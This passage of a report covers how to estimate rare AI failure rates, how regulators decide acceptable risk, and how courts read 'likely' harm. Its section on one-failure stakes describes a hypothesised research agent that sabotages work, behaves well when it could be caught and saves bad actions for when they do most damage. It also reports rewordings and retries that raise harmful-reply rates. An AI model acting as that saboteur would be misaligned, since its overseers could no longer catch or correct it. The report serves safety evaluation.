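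The wording of a request can affect the probability of a harmful reply almost as much as its subject does. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests, had a language model reword each one 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and estimated this probability for each version. Rewording often changed it by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the most harmful rewording. A test that includes only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk.

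People also retry requests. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Someone who keeps retrying will eventually succeed, and halving *p* only doubles the average number of attempts they need. Limiting attempts may prevent more harm from these users than lowering *p*.

Angell and colleagues measured the effect of retrying on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave only their most likely reply to each request, both replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they gave 10,000 replies to each request, sampled with the usual randomness, Llama produced at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. A large service could easily receive the same request from 10,000 people, even though few individuals would send it that many times.

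Putting an average *p* into the formula overestimates how quickly retries succeed. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed language models' repeated attempts at 128 maths problems. For each problem, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts followed 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The average across problems rose much more slowly, because a few problems had such a low *p* that the models kept failing at them.

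Suppose half of all harmful requests succeed 20% of the time and the other half succeed 0.2% of the time. Putting the average, 10.1%, into the formula gives an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The true chances are 99% for the first half and 4% for the second, which average about 51%. The formula therefore overstates the danger from requests that rarely succeed and understates it for those that succeed more often.

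None of this affects the expected total as long as the developer measures *p* on a representative sample of the questions people send, including retries. It does matter when the mix of questions changes, when the same person keeps asking, or when the developer needs to know the failure rate on the worst question.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to test for

Ordinary testing can't measure very low failure rates. Even the ChatGPT simulation, which drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, had a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour. A misbehaviour with a rate just below that threshold would still happen almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

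Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to forecast such failures from small tests. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when a test produces no harmful replies, some queries will have a higher elicitation probability than others. If a service receives queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. When all the probabilities are equal, this formula is the same as the one at the start of this section.

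They also forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries, and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. All three forecasts depend on queries too rare to appear in the test. A test of 1,000 queries gives some idea of the most dangerous 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but a service with 100,000 queries will also receive the most dangerous 1 in 100,000.

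To estimate that probability, the method converts each query's *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and takes the ten highest scores. It then fits a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line for the highest scores. Extending the line estimates the score, and hence the probability, for queries rarer than any in the test.

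The forecasts covered up to about three orders of magnitude more queries than the tests. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the worst-query risk in misuse, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Developers would rather overestimate the risk than underestimate it, and these forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

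With 1,000 test queries, estimates of aggregate risk were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk can be high even when no individual query is especially dangerous, because many small probabilities add up. A developer who fixed only the worst queries could therefore leave most of the risk in place.

These results don't yet justify a forecast for a service that handles billions of messages. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion would extend the line by six orders of magnitude, twice as far as Jones and colleagues could check. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask, some deliberately after seeing what fails. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because estimating it for any harmful reply would have required a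 great deal of repeated sampling.

Angell and colleagues address that last problem with importance sampling. They make a version of the model that is more likely to write harmful replies, sample from it, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/100 of a failure. The average of the corrected counts estimates how often the original model would fail.

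The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that failure rate, ordinary sampling with 500 replies would find no failures about 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. The experiments also used a language model to judge harm and covered only single replies from models that do not reason step by step before answering.

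Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst case on new queries. They estimated probabilities for a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the chance that at least one of the rest would exceed a given level of risk. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. Each request had 25 versions, so the random split put versions of nearly every request in both groups, and the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first. The result is stronger evidence for the statistical method than for a developer's ability to predict what future users will ask.

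A different approach divides a rare event into steps that are common enough to measure. If 1 reply in 10 exceeds a certain length, and 1 in 10 of those exceeds a greater length, then 1 in 100 replies exceeds the greater length. Adding more steps can extend the estimate to much rarer cases. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long replies, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method requires only the replies, so it works on commercial models. However, the researchers generated the prompts artificially and warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often such replies occur in deployment, so multiplying one of these probabilities by the number of messages a service receives would give a meaningless total.

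### When one failure is enough

Whether an average failure rate is enough for a safety case depends on how much damage one failure can do. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build their argument on this point in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, using the example of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debates in which one AI system looks for flaws in another's answers. If the training works, the agent gives wrong answers or takes bad actions in at most a small fraction ε of cases.

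The safety case then has to show that ε is low enough. In a low-stakes setting, a few bad actions can't cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues write *Z* for the smallest number of bad actions that could. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and ε is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of bad actions is ten. If sabotage needs 100 bad actions to succeed (*Z* = 100), ten are far too few. If it needs only one (*Z* = 1), the setting is high-stakes, and the chance of at least one bad action is above 99.99%, assuming each action fails independently.

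Buhl and colleagues' sketch assumes that every bad action has the worst possible effect and relies on there being too few of them to reach *Z*. The assumption is this strict because an agent that wanted to sabotage the research might behave well whenever the human judges could catch it and save its few bad actions for when they would do the most damage. The company also keeps the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection and resets it after each run, so bad actions can't accumulate from one run to the next. Even this might not be enough, because the agent uses the same underlying system in every run and could pursue the same plan across runs without communicating between them.

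In the low-stakes setting, the company also has time to correct the agent. It keeps retraining the agent during deployment, which should stop ε from rising as the tasks change. Some bad actions will occur before each round of retraining, and that is tolerable only if the damage from the worst action, multiplied by the number of actions between rounds, is small compared with what is at stake. Retraining comes too late when a single action can be decisive. For that case, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking several possible actions before the agent takes any of them, but they don't think this would fully solve the problem. They also say that even their low-stakes argument is not strong with current techniques.

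A low-stakes setting in this sense can still involve serious injuries. An excessive dose could kill a pharmacy customer. But if the claim in the safety case is that fewer than one customer in a million will be seriously harmed each year, a single wrong dose doesn't refute it, and a reliable bound on the average rate can support it. The stakes are higher if the pharmacy's stock-ordering agent can read and send every customer's medical records. One bad action could expose all of them, so a failure rate of one in a million tasks would offer little assurance to a company that runs a million tasks a year. The pharmacy would do better to remove access to the records, which the agent doesn't need for ordering stock.

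## Ways of deciding how much risk is acceptable

Regulators in older industries use a risk acceptance criterion to decide how often a system may fail. This is a rule, fixed in advance, that defines what level of risk is low enough to proceed. Regulators can set an upper limit on risk, or make operators keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost far too much for the risk it removes. They can also compare a new technology with whatever people already use, or weigh its harm against its benefit. These four rules can allow different failure rates for the same chatbot.

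### A fixed ceiling

A fixed ceiling is a maximum probability of a stated harm per unit of exposure. The main reason to use one is that it protects each person, however much everyone else stands to gain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds that a limit set in advance stops a company from seeing its risk estimate first and then deciding that it is acceptable.

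The best-known ceiling comes from aviation. US regulations state in words that a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplies numbers in its guidance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets these limits on the average probability per flight-hour:

| Severity | Typical effect on people other than the crew | Limit per flight-hour, roughly |
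|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure by starting from a target for the whole aircraft of less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight-hours.

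A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million flight-hours, so a failure at the limit of one per billion flight-hours has about a 9% chance of ever happening in that fleet. By contrast, a chatbot that fails once in a billion messages and handles a billion messages a day would fail about once a day.

The FAA treats meeting the numerical target as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it will hardly ever accept a calculation that a single failure is too rare to matter. An engineer who followed that rule would not rely on the pharmacy's filter alone to protect a customer from a fatal dose, however well the filter did in tests.

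Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) measures risk per person per year instead. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, treats an annual risk above 1 in 10,000 of dying in an accident as unacceptable. Below 1 in a million a year, ONR's inspectors stop pressing for improvements as long as the estimate is credible. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the corresponding figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year for the whole site.

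The typical pharmacy customer has a 1 in 1.25 million chance of serious injury in a year, below ONR's lower figure. The carer who asks 20 questions a day has a chance of about 1 in 3,400, above ONR's upper figure. But ONR's figures are for deaths. If one serious injury in ten were fatal, the carer's risk of death would be about 1 in 34,000, between the two figures. ONR normally assesses the most exposed member of the public, so the pharmacy could not satisfy ONR with the risk for a typical customer.

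The safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, are also ceilings, but they limit the failure of a safeguard rather than the risk to a person. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, lists the maximum for each level:

| Level | Safeguard that acts once a year or less: failures per demand | Safeguard that acts more often: dangerous failures per hour |
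|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

An engineer chooses a safety integrity level (SIL) by working backwards from a risk that someone has accepted. Suppose gas leaks at a plant would kill someone once in 10 years without a shut-off valve, and the operator accepts one death in 10,000 years. The valve must cut the risk by a factor of 1,000, so it may fail at most once in 1,000 demands, which calls for SIL 3.

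The pharmacy's filter acts about twice an hour and lets an excessive dose through once every 25 hours, a rate 4,000 times the loosest hourly limit. But when an industrial safeguard fails, someone is often hurt, whereas only about 1 in 1,000 customers who receive a wrong dose is seriously injured. Copying the limit without adjusting for *q* would therefore make the chatbot look far more dangerous than it is.

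All these schemes require worse harms to be rarer. Part of the reason is that an accident that does ten times the damage must be ten times rarer to cause the same expected harm. ONR's limits for people living near a site allow an accident that exposes someone to between 0.1 and 1 millisievert of radiation up to once a year, and each tenfold increase in the dose cuts the permitted frequency by a factor of ten. Large accidents also do damage that many small ones don't, such as forcing a whole region to evacuate, which is a reason to make their limits stricter than equal expected harm would require.

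A limit on risk can be useful even if it is only roughly right, because everyone knows in advance what will count as too much. The numbers can look arbitrary. Koessler and colleagues report that limits on accidents with 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country, and that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from somewhere else. A limit also has to cover a stated set of dangers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If they had kept separate limits, the permitted total would have grown with each new danger added to the list. A chatbot developer with one limit for wrong doses and another for missed drug interactions has the same problem unless it also limits the total risk.

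### As low as reasonably practicable

A ceiling gives an operator no reason to reduce risk further once it is below the limit. British law therefore adds a duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that an operator must adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Neither the courts nor ONR has a formula for "grossly", but for high risks ONR starts from a factor of 10, a figure from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

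ONR combines this duty with its two ceilings. It calls risks between them "tolerable" rather than acceptable, meaning that people put up with the risk for some benefit and expect the operator to keep reducing it. The legal duty still applies below the lower ceiling, although inspectors turn their attention elsewhere. The justification is that the operator knows the plant best, so it should have to look for improvements and explain why it has rejected any of them.

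The international chain's chatbot seriously injures 80 of its 100 million customers a year. If a second filter would prevent half of these injuries, and the chain values preventing each one at £500,000, the filter is worth £20 million a year. With a factor of 10, the chain would have to install it unless it cost more than £200 million a year, though a reviewer might accept a lower factor because each customer's risk is small. For the original pharmacy, with 100,000 customers, the same calculation gives a limit of £200,000 a year. ALARP therefore requires more of a large service than of a small one even when their customers face identical risks, whereas a ceiling on individual risk would set the same requirement for both.

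Many in the nuclear industry think the duty has made regulation too cautious. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed the rules for the British government, wrote in its interim report that the way companies and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is acting on all the recommendations and expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027.

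In response to the charge of vagueness, ONR says that operators seldom have to calculate anything. They start from "relevant good practice", the published standards and established methods that ONR accepts as satisfying the law. For familiar hazards, following these is usually enough. This answer is weaker for AI, where good practice is only a few years old and changes with each generation of models. Some improvements to a chatbot cost almost nothing, though. The pharmacy could have every reply about doses end with a reminder to check the packet, and ALARP would require this if the reminder prevented even a few injuries, whatever the chatbot's failure rate.

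Other improvements have drawbacks that don't appear in the company's accounts. A stricter filter would block some correct answers, and a customer who can't get an answer may guess, so the lowest rate of wrong doses isn't necessarily the safest choice. ONR expects operators to balance linked risks of this kind.

### No worse than what exists

One way to set an acceptable risk is to require that a new service be at least as safe as the one it replaces. In the debate about self-driving cars, this rule is called "positive risk balance". A German ethics commission adopted it in 2017, writing that the authorities could not justify licensing automated cars unless the cars were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The rule is appealing because it doesn't require people to agree on an ideal level of safety. If they already tolerate the harm from human drivers, a car that does less harm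 seems hard to oppose.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the American average as about one death per 74 million miles. A car that was 10% safer would cause one per 82 million. But the average includes drunk drivers, snow and old cars, whereas a new automated car may drive only on city streets in good weather. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest, so the choice of comparison can matter more than a large improvement in the car.

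An AI system can also beat the human average because of a safeguard that people could use too. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that are safer than average only because they all have automatic emergency braking. A person driving the same car would be safer than the computer driver. The pharmacy could likewise credit its chatbot with an improvement that came from the filter if it compared the filtered chatbot with staff whose answers nobody checks. If the chatbot does better only because of the filter, staff with a filter could be safer than either.

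Their most serious objection is that a better average can hide new risks to particular groups. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that an automated vehicle that "kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 additional pedestrians" might be unacceptable, although it saves 900 lives overall. The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose the pharmacy's staff give an excessive dose in 1 answer out of 10,000 and the chatbot does so in 1 out of 25,000. If all the chatbot's errors occur in the 1% of questions that contain serious spelling mistakes, the customers who write those questions get an excessive dose in 1 reply out of 250, 40 times the rate for staff.

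Koopman and Widen still consider the comparison necessary, but not sufficient. They add further conditions, including that a car must not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people. A 2020 European Commission report similarly recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before. Such a condition would be difficult to apply strictly, because any large change will make someone slightly worse off and a developer can define groups in endless ways. It is more workable if the developer names the groups before looking at the results.

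Khlaaf and West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject average human performance as a limit for safety-critical AI. They argue that AI systems fail in ways that are unpredictably different from human errors, so a system that matches the human average isn't necessarily as safe as a human. For example, every copy of a chatbot shares the same faults, which is a good reason to limit the size of the worst event as well as the average. It is a weaker reason to ignore the comparison with humans, because a customer who can't use the chatbot will still ask somebody else.

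### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

AI developers often use a version of this comparison called marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what exists without it. People could plan cyberattacks before language models existed, so it would make little sense to hold a developer responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to set limits on the added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but they want developers to express it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

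A rule that limits how much risk a new model may add needs a baseline, which is difficult to choose. The baseline could be a world with no AI, a world with the models already on sale, or one with those models except the developer's own. Suppose hospitals in a country have a 10% chance of a major cyberattack each year, and the rule allows each new model to add one percentage point to the risk at the time of its release. After ten models, the chance could be 20% even if every developer obeyed the rule.

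Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers also count the models they expect from competitors, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

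A developer can argue that withholding its model achieves little when customers can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. That may be true of any single release, but every developer can make the same argument, and total risk rises as each one acts on it. Fixing the baseline at a certain date or capping total risk would prevent this, but the last developer to arrive would then have to make up for the risk the others had added. No company can enforce a cap on total risk by itself, so that version of the rule needs a regulator.

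### Weighing cost against benefit

Cost-benefit analysis accepts a risk if the expected benefits are larger than the expected harm. Its justification is that safety isn't the only thing people value, and that refusing a small risk can mean losing a large benefit. The chain's 80 injuries a year cost £40 million at £500,000 each. If the chatbot saved its customers time and trouble worth £100 million, the rule would approve it. The rule would also tell the chain to buy the second filter only if it cost less than £20 million a year, whereas ALARP with a factor of 10 would make the chain pay up to ten times as much. (American courts use a related balance of precaution against expected loss to decide whether someone was negligent.)

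Few regulators seem to have set their limits this way, though Koessler and colleagues name shipping as the exception. Maritime regulators took aviation as their model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They used company revenue to measure aviation's benefit, calculated the benefit per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. With invented figures, if airlines earned £10 billion for each death, a shipping sector that earned £50 billion a year would be allowed five deaths a year.

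Koessler and colleagues note that revenue is a poor measure of AI's value because it may miss benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. A free chatbot could help millions of people and earn nothing. Comparing total benefits with total harms also ignores who gains and who loses. In medicine, the patient who takes a drug's risk usually gets its benefit too, but the victim of a scam written with a chatbot gets no benefit from that use.

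Even the harms are hard to add up. Khlaaf and West cite a distinction that Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, drew between one person disabled for a year and 365 people disabled for a day each. A simple sum treats the two as equal, but someone who cares about individuals will think the first much worse. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that every company that releases a product has already traded harm against benefit, and that a written calculation at least lets others see the trade. That doesn't resolve the problem of who bears the harm, and the usual remedy is to also limit how much any one person has to bear.

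### What people say they accept

Regulators could ask the public instead. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues (2018), which found that people would tolerate self-driving cars if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and broadly accept them if they were about 100 times as safe. Based on the American average, the tolerable level is one death per 300 to 370 million miles and the broadly acceptable level is one per 7.4 billion miles. By these figures, a car that was 10% safer than human drivers would pass a simple comparison with them but fall far short of what the public would tolerate.

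The survey answers concern cars, and we can't convert them into a number for chatbots. People may also demand more safety in a questionnaire than they do when offered a cheap and convenient service. Some regulators have therefore looked at the risks people already take in activities such as driving. Starr recommended that the upper limit on risk from nuclear power match the risks of routine living, which he put at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, the same as ONR's upper figure today. But people choose to drive and can slow down when it rains, while someone whose pharmacy replaces its telephone line with a chatbot has much less choice.

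### Whether AI needs explicit risk thresholds, and who should set them

Koessler and colleagues examine whether AI companies should adopt risk thresholds, which are explicit limits on the probability and severity of harm. They see several advantages over limits on what a model can do. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, while a capability may turn out to be harmless. It lets a company treat different dangers consistently, because deaths from cyberattacks and biological weapons are counted in the same unit. It also ties the risk estimate to a decision, so a company can't commission an assessment and then ignore it, or as easily change the standard afterwards. Finally, developers remain free to find better safeguards because today's methods aren't fixed in law.

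The main argument against a strict limit on risk is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers understand the models poorly, and governments hold much of the information about likely attackers. General-purpose models also have so many uses that a developer can't foresee all the consequences. A strict limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Choosing the limit requires deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty, and people disagree about both.

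Koessler and colleagues think some of these problems are manageable. Regulators could specify which consequences count, check the estimates, or have separate assessors judge each step of an attack so that no single assessor controls the total estimate. For now, though, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and that neither companies nor regulators base a decision solely on a risk estimate.

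They were writing about catastrophes, and the balance is different for everyday harm from a deployed chatbot. The pharmacy can estimate *p* from its logs, so the incentive to produce a low estimate mostly affects *q*, which is harder to measure. Deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate. ONR doesn't apply its numerical framework to security, reasoning that an intelligent adversary plans around the defences and that numerical estimates don't suit such threats. A limit on accidental wrong doses can therefore be firmer than a limit on how often determined users extract instructions for making poison.

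Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with who decides how much risk is acceptable. They argue that society has to determine through democratic deliberation how much harm to human life it will accept, and that AI companies have taken over this decision in the absence of agreed limits. They follow Starr, who held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. They also object to developers using a safety case to produce a target instead of to show that the system meets one.

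Khlaaf and West write mainly about military AI, where the people at risk have little say, but the principle applies to any company that sets the limit on harm to its own customers. Their history simplifies the record somewhat. The aviation figure depends on a round guess of 100 failure conditions, and most of ONR's figures are guidance for its inspectors rather than law. Although the British taskforce thought regulation was too strict, it too wanted the elected government to define tolerable risk.

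Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set thresholds, but they want companies to start experimenting now. If a company publishes its limit and the reasons for it, customers and regulators can at least dispute them. Developers will find little to copy from existing AI standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these standards address narrower systems than today's general-purpose models.

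### What EU rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires that risk be judged acceptable but does not set a numerical limit. Article 9(5), quoted by Koessler and colleagues, covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the duties for these systems apply, the risk that remains after all safeguards must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. For general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, the Act calls for measures that are proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. The Act also sets a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, but this identifies models that need closer scrutiny and does not limit how much harm they may cause.

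The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to help developers comply with the EU AI Act, is more specific about procedure. Companies that sign it must define their acceptance criteria in advance and justify them. For the main systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, the criteria are measurable tiers of model capability. Companies may add risk estimates to these tiers and must allow a safety margin. They may proceed with development or release only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code doesn't set a maximum probability of harm either, so two companies could both follow it while accepting very different failure rates.

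## What "likely harm" means in law

Many laws let someone act on a harm that has not happened yet if it is "likely" or there is a "substantial risk" of it. A court applying such a law has to settle both the risk threshold, which is how probable the future harm must be, and the standard of proof, which is how sure the court must be that the claim in front of it is true. A court could therefore meet the strictest standard of proof by being sure that there is a one-in-ten chance of harm, even though it believes the harm will probably never happen.

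When a statute lets a court act on "likely" harm, "likely" does not necessarily mean more likely than not. People often confuse this threshold with the standard of proof because lawyers use nearly the same phrases for both. In most civil cases the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, under which a fact counts as proved if it is more likely than not. Law Gazette's *Care orders* reports an appeal in which the trial judge had made this mistake, equating the likelihood of harm to a child with probability.

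### When a child is "likely" to suffer harm

An English court can place a child in care only if it is "satisfied" that the child is suffering significant harm or is likely to suffer it. The leading interpretation is *Re H (Minors)* (1996), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A 15-year-old girl had told the police that her mother's partner had sexually abused her since she was seven or eight. The local authority applied for care orders for her three younger sisters and pursued them even after a jury acquitted the partner of rape. Its only argument was that a man who had abused one girl was likely to abuse the others.

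Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading judgment, read "likely" in the statute as "a possibility that cannot sensibly be ignored", given how grave the feared harm is. One of the lawyers had argued that the word had to mean more likely than not. Lord Nicholls replied that it has another everyday meaning. A walker who asks whether it is likely to rain on Kinder Scout, a hill in northern England, wants to know whether there is a real risk of rain.

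He rejected a 50% threshold because a child may need protection just as much from a risk somewhat below 50% as from one above it, and he saw nothing special about 50% from the parents' point of view either. A low threshold also has a limited effect, because crossing it only allows the court to make an order. The court must then decide whether an order would be good for the child.

Lord Lloyd disagreed with the majority about the outcome but agreed with them about what "likely" means. He explained that the lawyer's argument confused what the local authority had to prove, a likelihood of harm, with the standard of proof.

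The severity of the harm affects the risk threshold. In *In re S-B (Children)* (2009), the judges observed that a lower probability would justify acting to prevent a child's death than to prevent the child from missing school. Severity does not change the standard of proof in these cases. Lord Nicholls said that a serious allegation may need stronger evidence, but only because serious abuse is rarer than minor mistreatment and so less probable to begin with. Later judges warned that this isn't always true. If someone has clearly assaulted a baby and only two people could have done it, the rarity of such assaults is no reason to doubt that one of them did.

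### Suspicions that don't count

The application for care orders in *Re H* failed despite the low threshold. The trial judge suspected that the girl was telling the truth but did not find it proved. By three votes to two, the Lords held that a prediction of harm must rest on facts proved on the balance of probabilities, not on a judge's remaining suspicions.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the man abused the eldest girl and that, if he did, there is a 50% chance he will abuse a sister. The chance of future abuse by this route is 20%, which nobody could sensibly ignore. But the majority's rule treats the unproved 40% as zero, so the predicted risk is also zero. If the judge's estimate rose to 60%, the abuse would count as a fact and the predicted risk would jump to 50%. Lord Lloyd objected that a court should weigh all the evidence when judging the risk, including evidence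 too weak to prove abuse.

The majority's rule gives a worse forecast, but its purpose is to protect families from unjustified intervention. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013) repeats Lady Hale's defence of the rule from an earlier case. A judge can seldom say that there is no real possibility of abuse, so if a possibility were enough, accused parents would in effect have to prove their innocence, and the threshold would give families no such protection.

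A low risk threshold does not relax the standard of proof for the facts behind the prediction, though this rule can still be hard to accept. In the *S-B* case, someone had bruised a four-week-old baby. The judge thought only one parent was responsible but could not rule out either. She later put the chance that it was the father at 60%. She concluded that there was a real possibility that the mother had done it, and therefore a real possibility that the mother would injure her next child. The Supreme Court held that a judge could not reason this way.

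### "Could well happen", one in ten, and more likely than not

The Lords also chose a low threshold in a case with much lower stakes, *SCA Packaging Ltd v Boyle* (2009), which the law firm Thompsons summarises. Mrs Boyle had had several growths on her vocal cords and kept them from returning with a strict routine to protect her voice. When her employer proposed to remove a partition beside her office, she said the extra noise would harm her health. British law treated a controlled condition as a disability if it would be "likely" to have substantial effects without treatment, and the Lords held that "likely" meant "could well happen".

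According to Mental Health Law Online, Lord Rodger tied the meaning of "likely" to medical practice. The risk had to make it worthwhile for a doctor to prescribe continuing treatment, and doctors often do so when a relapse is less likely than not. The Lords also doubted that anyone could reliably say whether a future event has more than a 50% chance, whereas people constantly judge whether a risk justifies precautions. Their reading contradicted earlier English decisions and official guidance, according to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*.

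The U.S. Supreme Court came closer to giving a number in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). A person facing deportation could seek withholding of deportation, which required persecution to be more likely than not, or asylum, which required a "well-founded fear" of persecution. The government wanted courts to apply the more-likely-than-not test to both, and the Court refused.

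Part of the reason was the wording, since people can have good grounds to fear something that probably won't happen. Justice Stevens wrote that someone with a 10% chance of being shot, tortured or otherwise persecuted could have a well-founded fear. The consequences also differed, because the government had to grant withholding to anyone who qualified but could still refuse asylum to someone with a well-founded fear. The 10% was an example rather than a threshold, and the commentary *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* notes that the Court did not give a definitive meaning for "well-founded fear".

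"Likely" can still mean more likely than not. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a British court may stop a publication before trial only if the person objecting is "likely" to win. According to Law Gazette's *Raising the bar for confidence injunctions*, the House of Lords read this as a chance above 50%, except in exceptional circumstances. Lord Nicholls again gave the leading judgment. Parliament had added the rule to protect free speech, and a low threshold would have let people silence newspapers with weak claims.

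A simple calculation helps explain why one judge could give the same word two meanings. Let *r* be the probability of harm, *H* how bad it is to fail to prevent that harm, and *W* how bad it is to intervene unnecessarily. Intervening is worthwhile if *r* × *H* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *W*, which means that *r* must be above *W* / (*W* + *H*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If failing to protect someone is nine times as bad as intervening unnecessarily, it is 10%. The judges didn't calculate anything like this, and the formula assumes that the intervention works. But it fits their decisions fairly well, including the idea that a lower probability is enough when the harm is graver.

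### Asking judges and jurors for a number

Civil commitment is the detention of people for treatment because they are dangerous to themselves or others. The statutes typically refer to "danger", "likelihood" or "substantial risk", and researchers have asked the people who apply these terms what probability they take them to mean.

Monahan and Silver (2003), in *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, asked 26 judges which of five classes of patients, taken from an earlier study of violence, was dangerous enough to justify short-term commitment. As a group, the judges chose the third class, whose members had a 26% chance of committing a violent act. By the formula above, this choice treats a failure to prevent violence as about three times as bad as an unnecessary short detention. The judges' answers varied greatly, however, and they could choose among only five probabilities.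 A survey of 26 people also can't establish what judges in general think.

The probabilities people are given to choose from can strongly affect their answers. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1994), Slovic and Monahan gave 191 people, mostly university students, short descriptions of 32 imaginary patients. They estimated the chance that each patient would harm someone within three years and said whether they would force the patient into treatment. Half used a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, and the other half used one that ran from below 1 in 1,000 to "greater than 40%".

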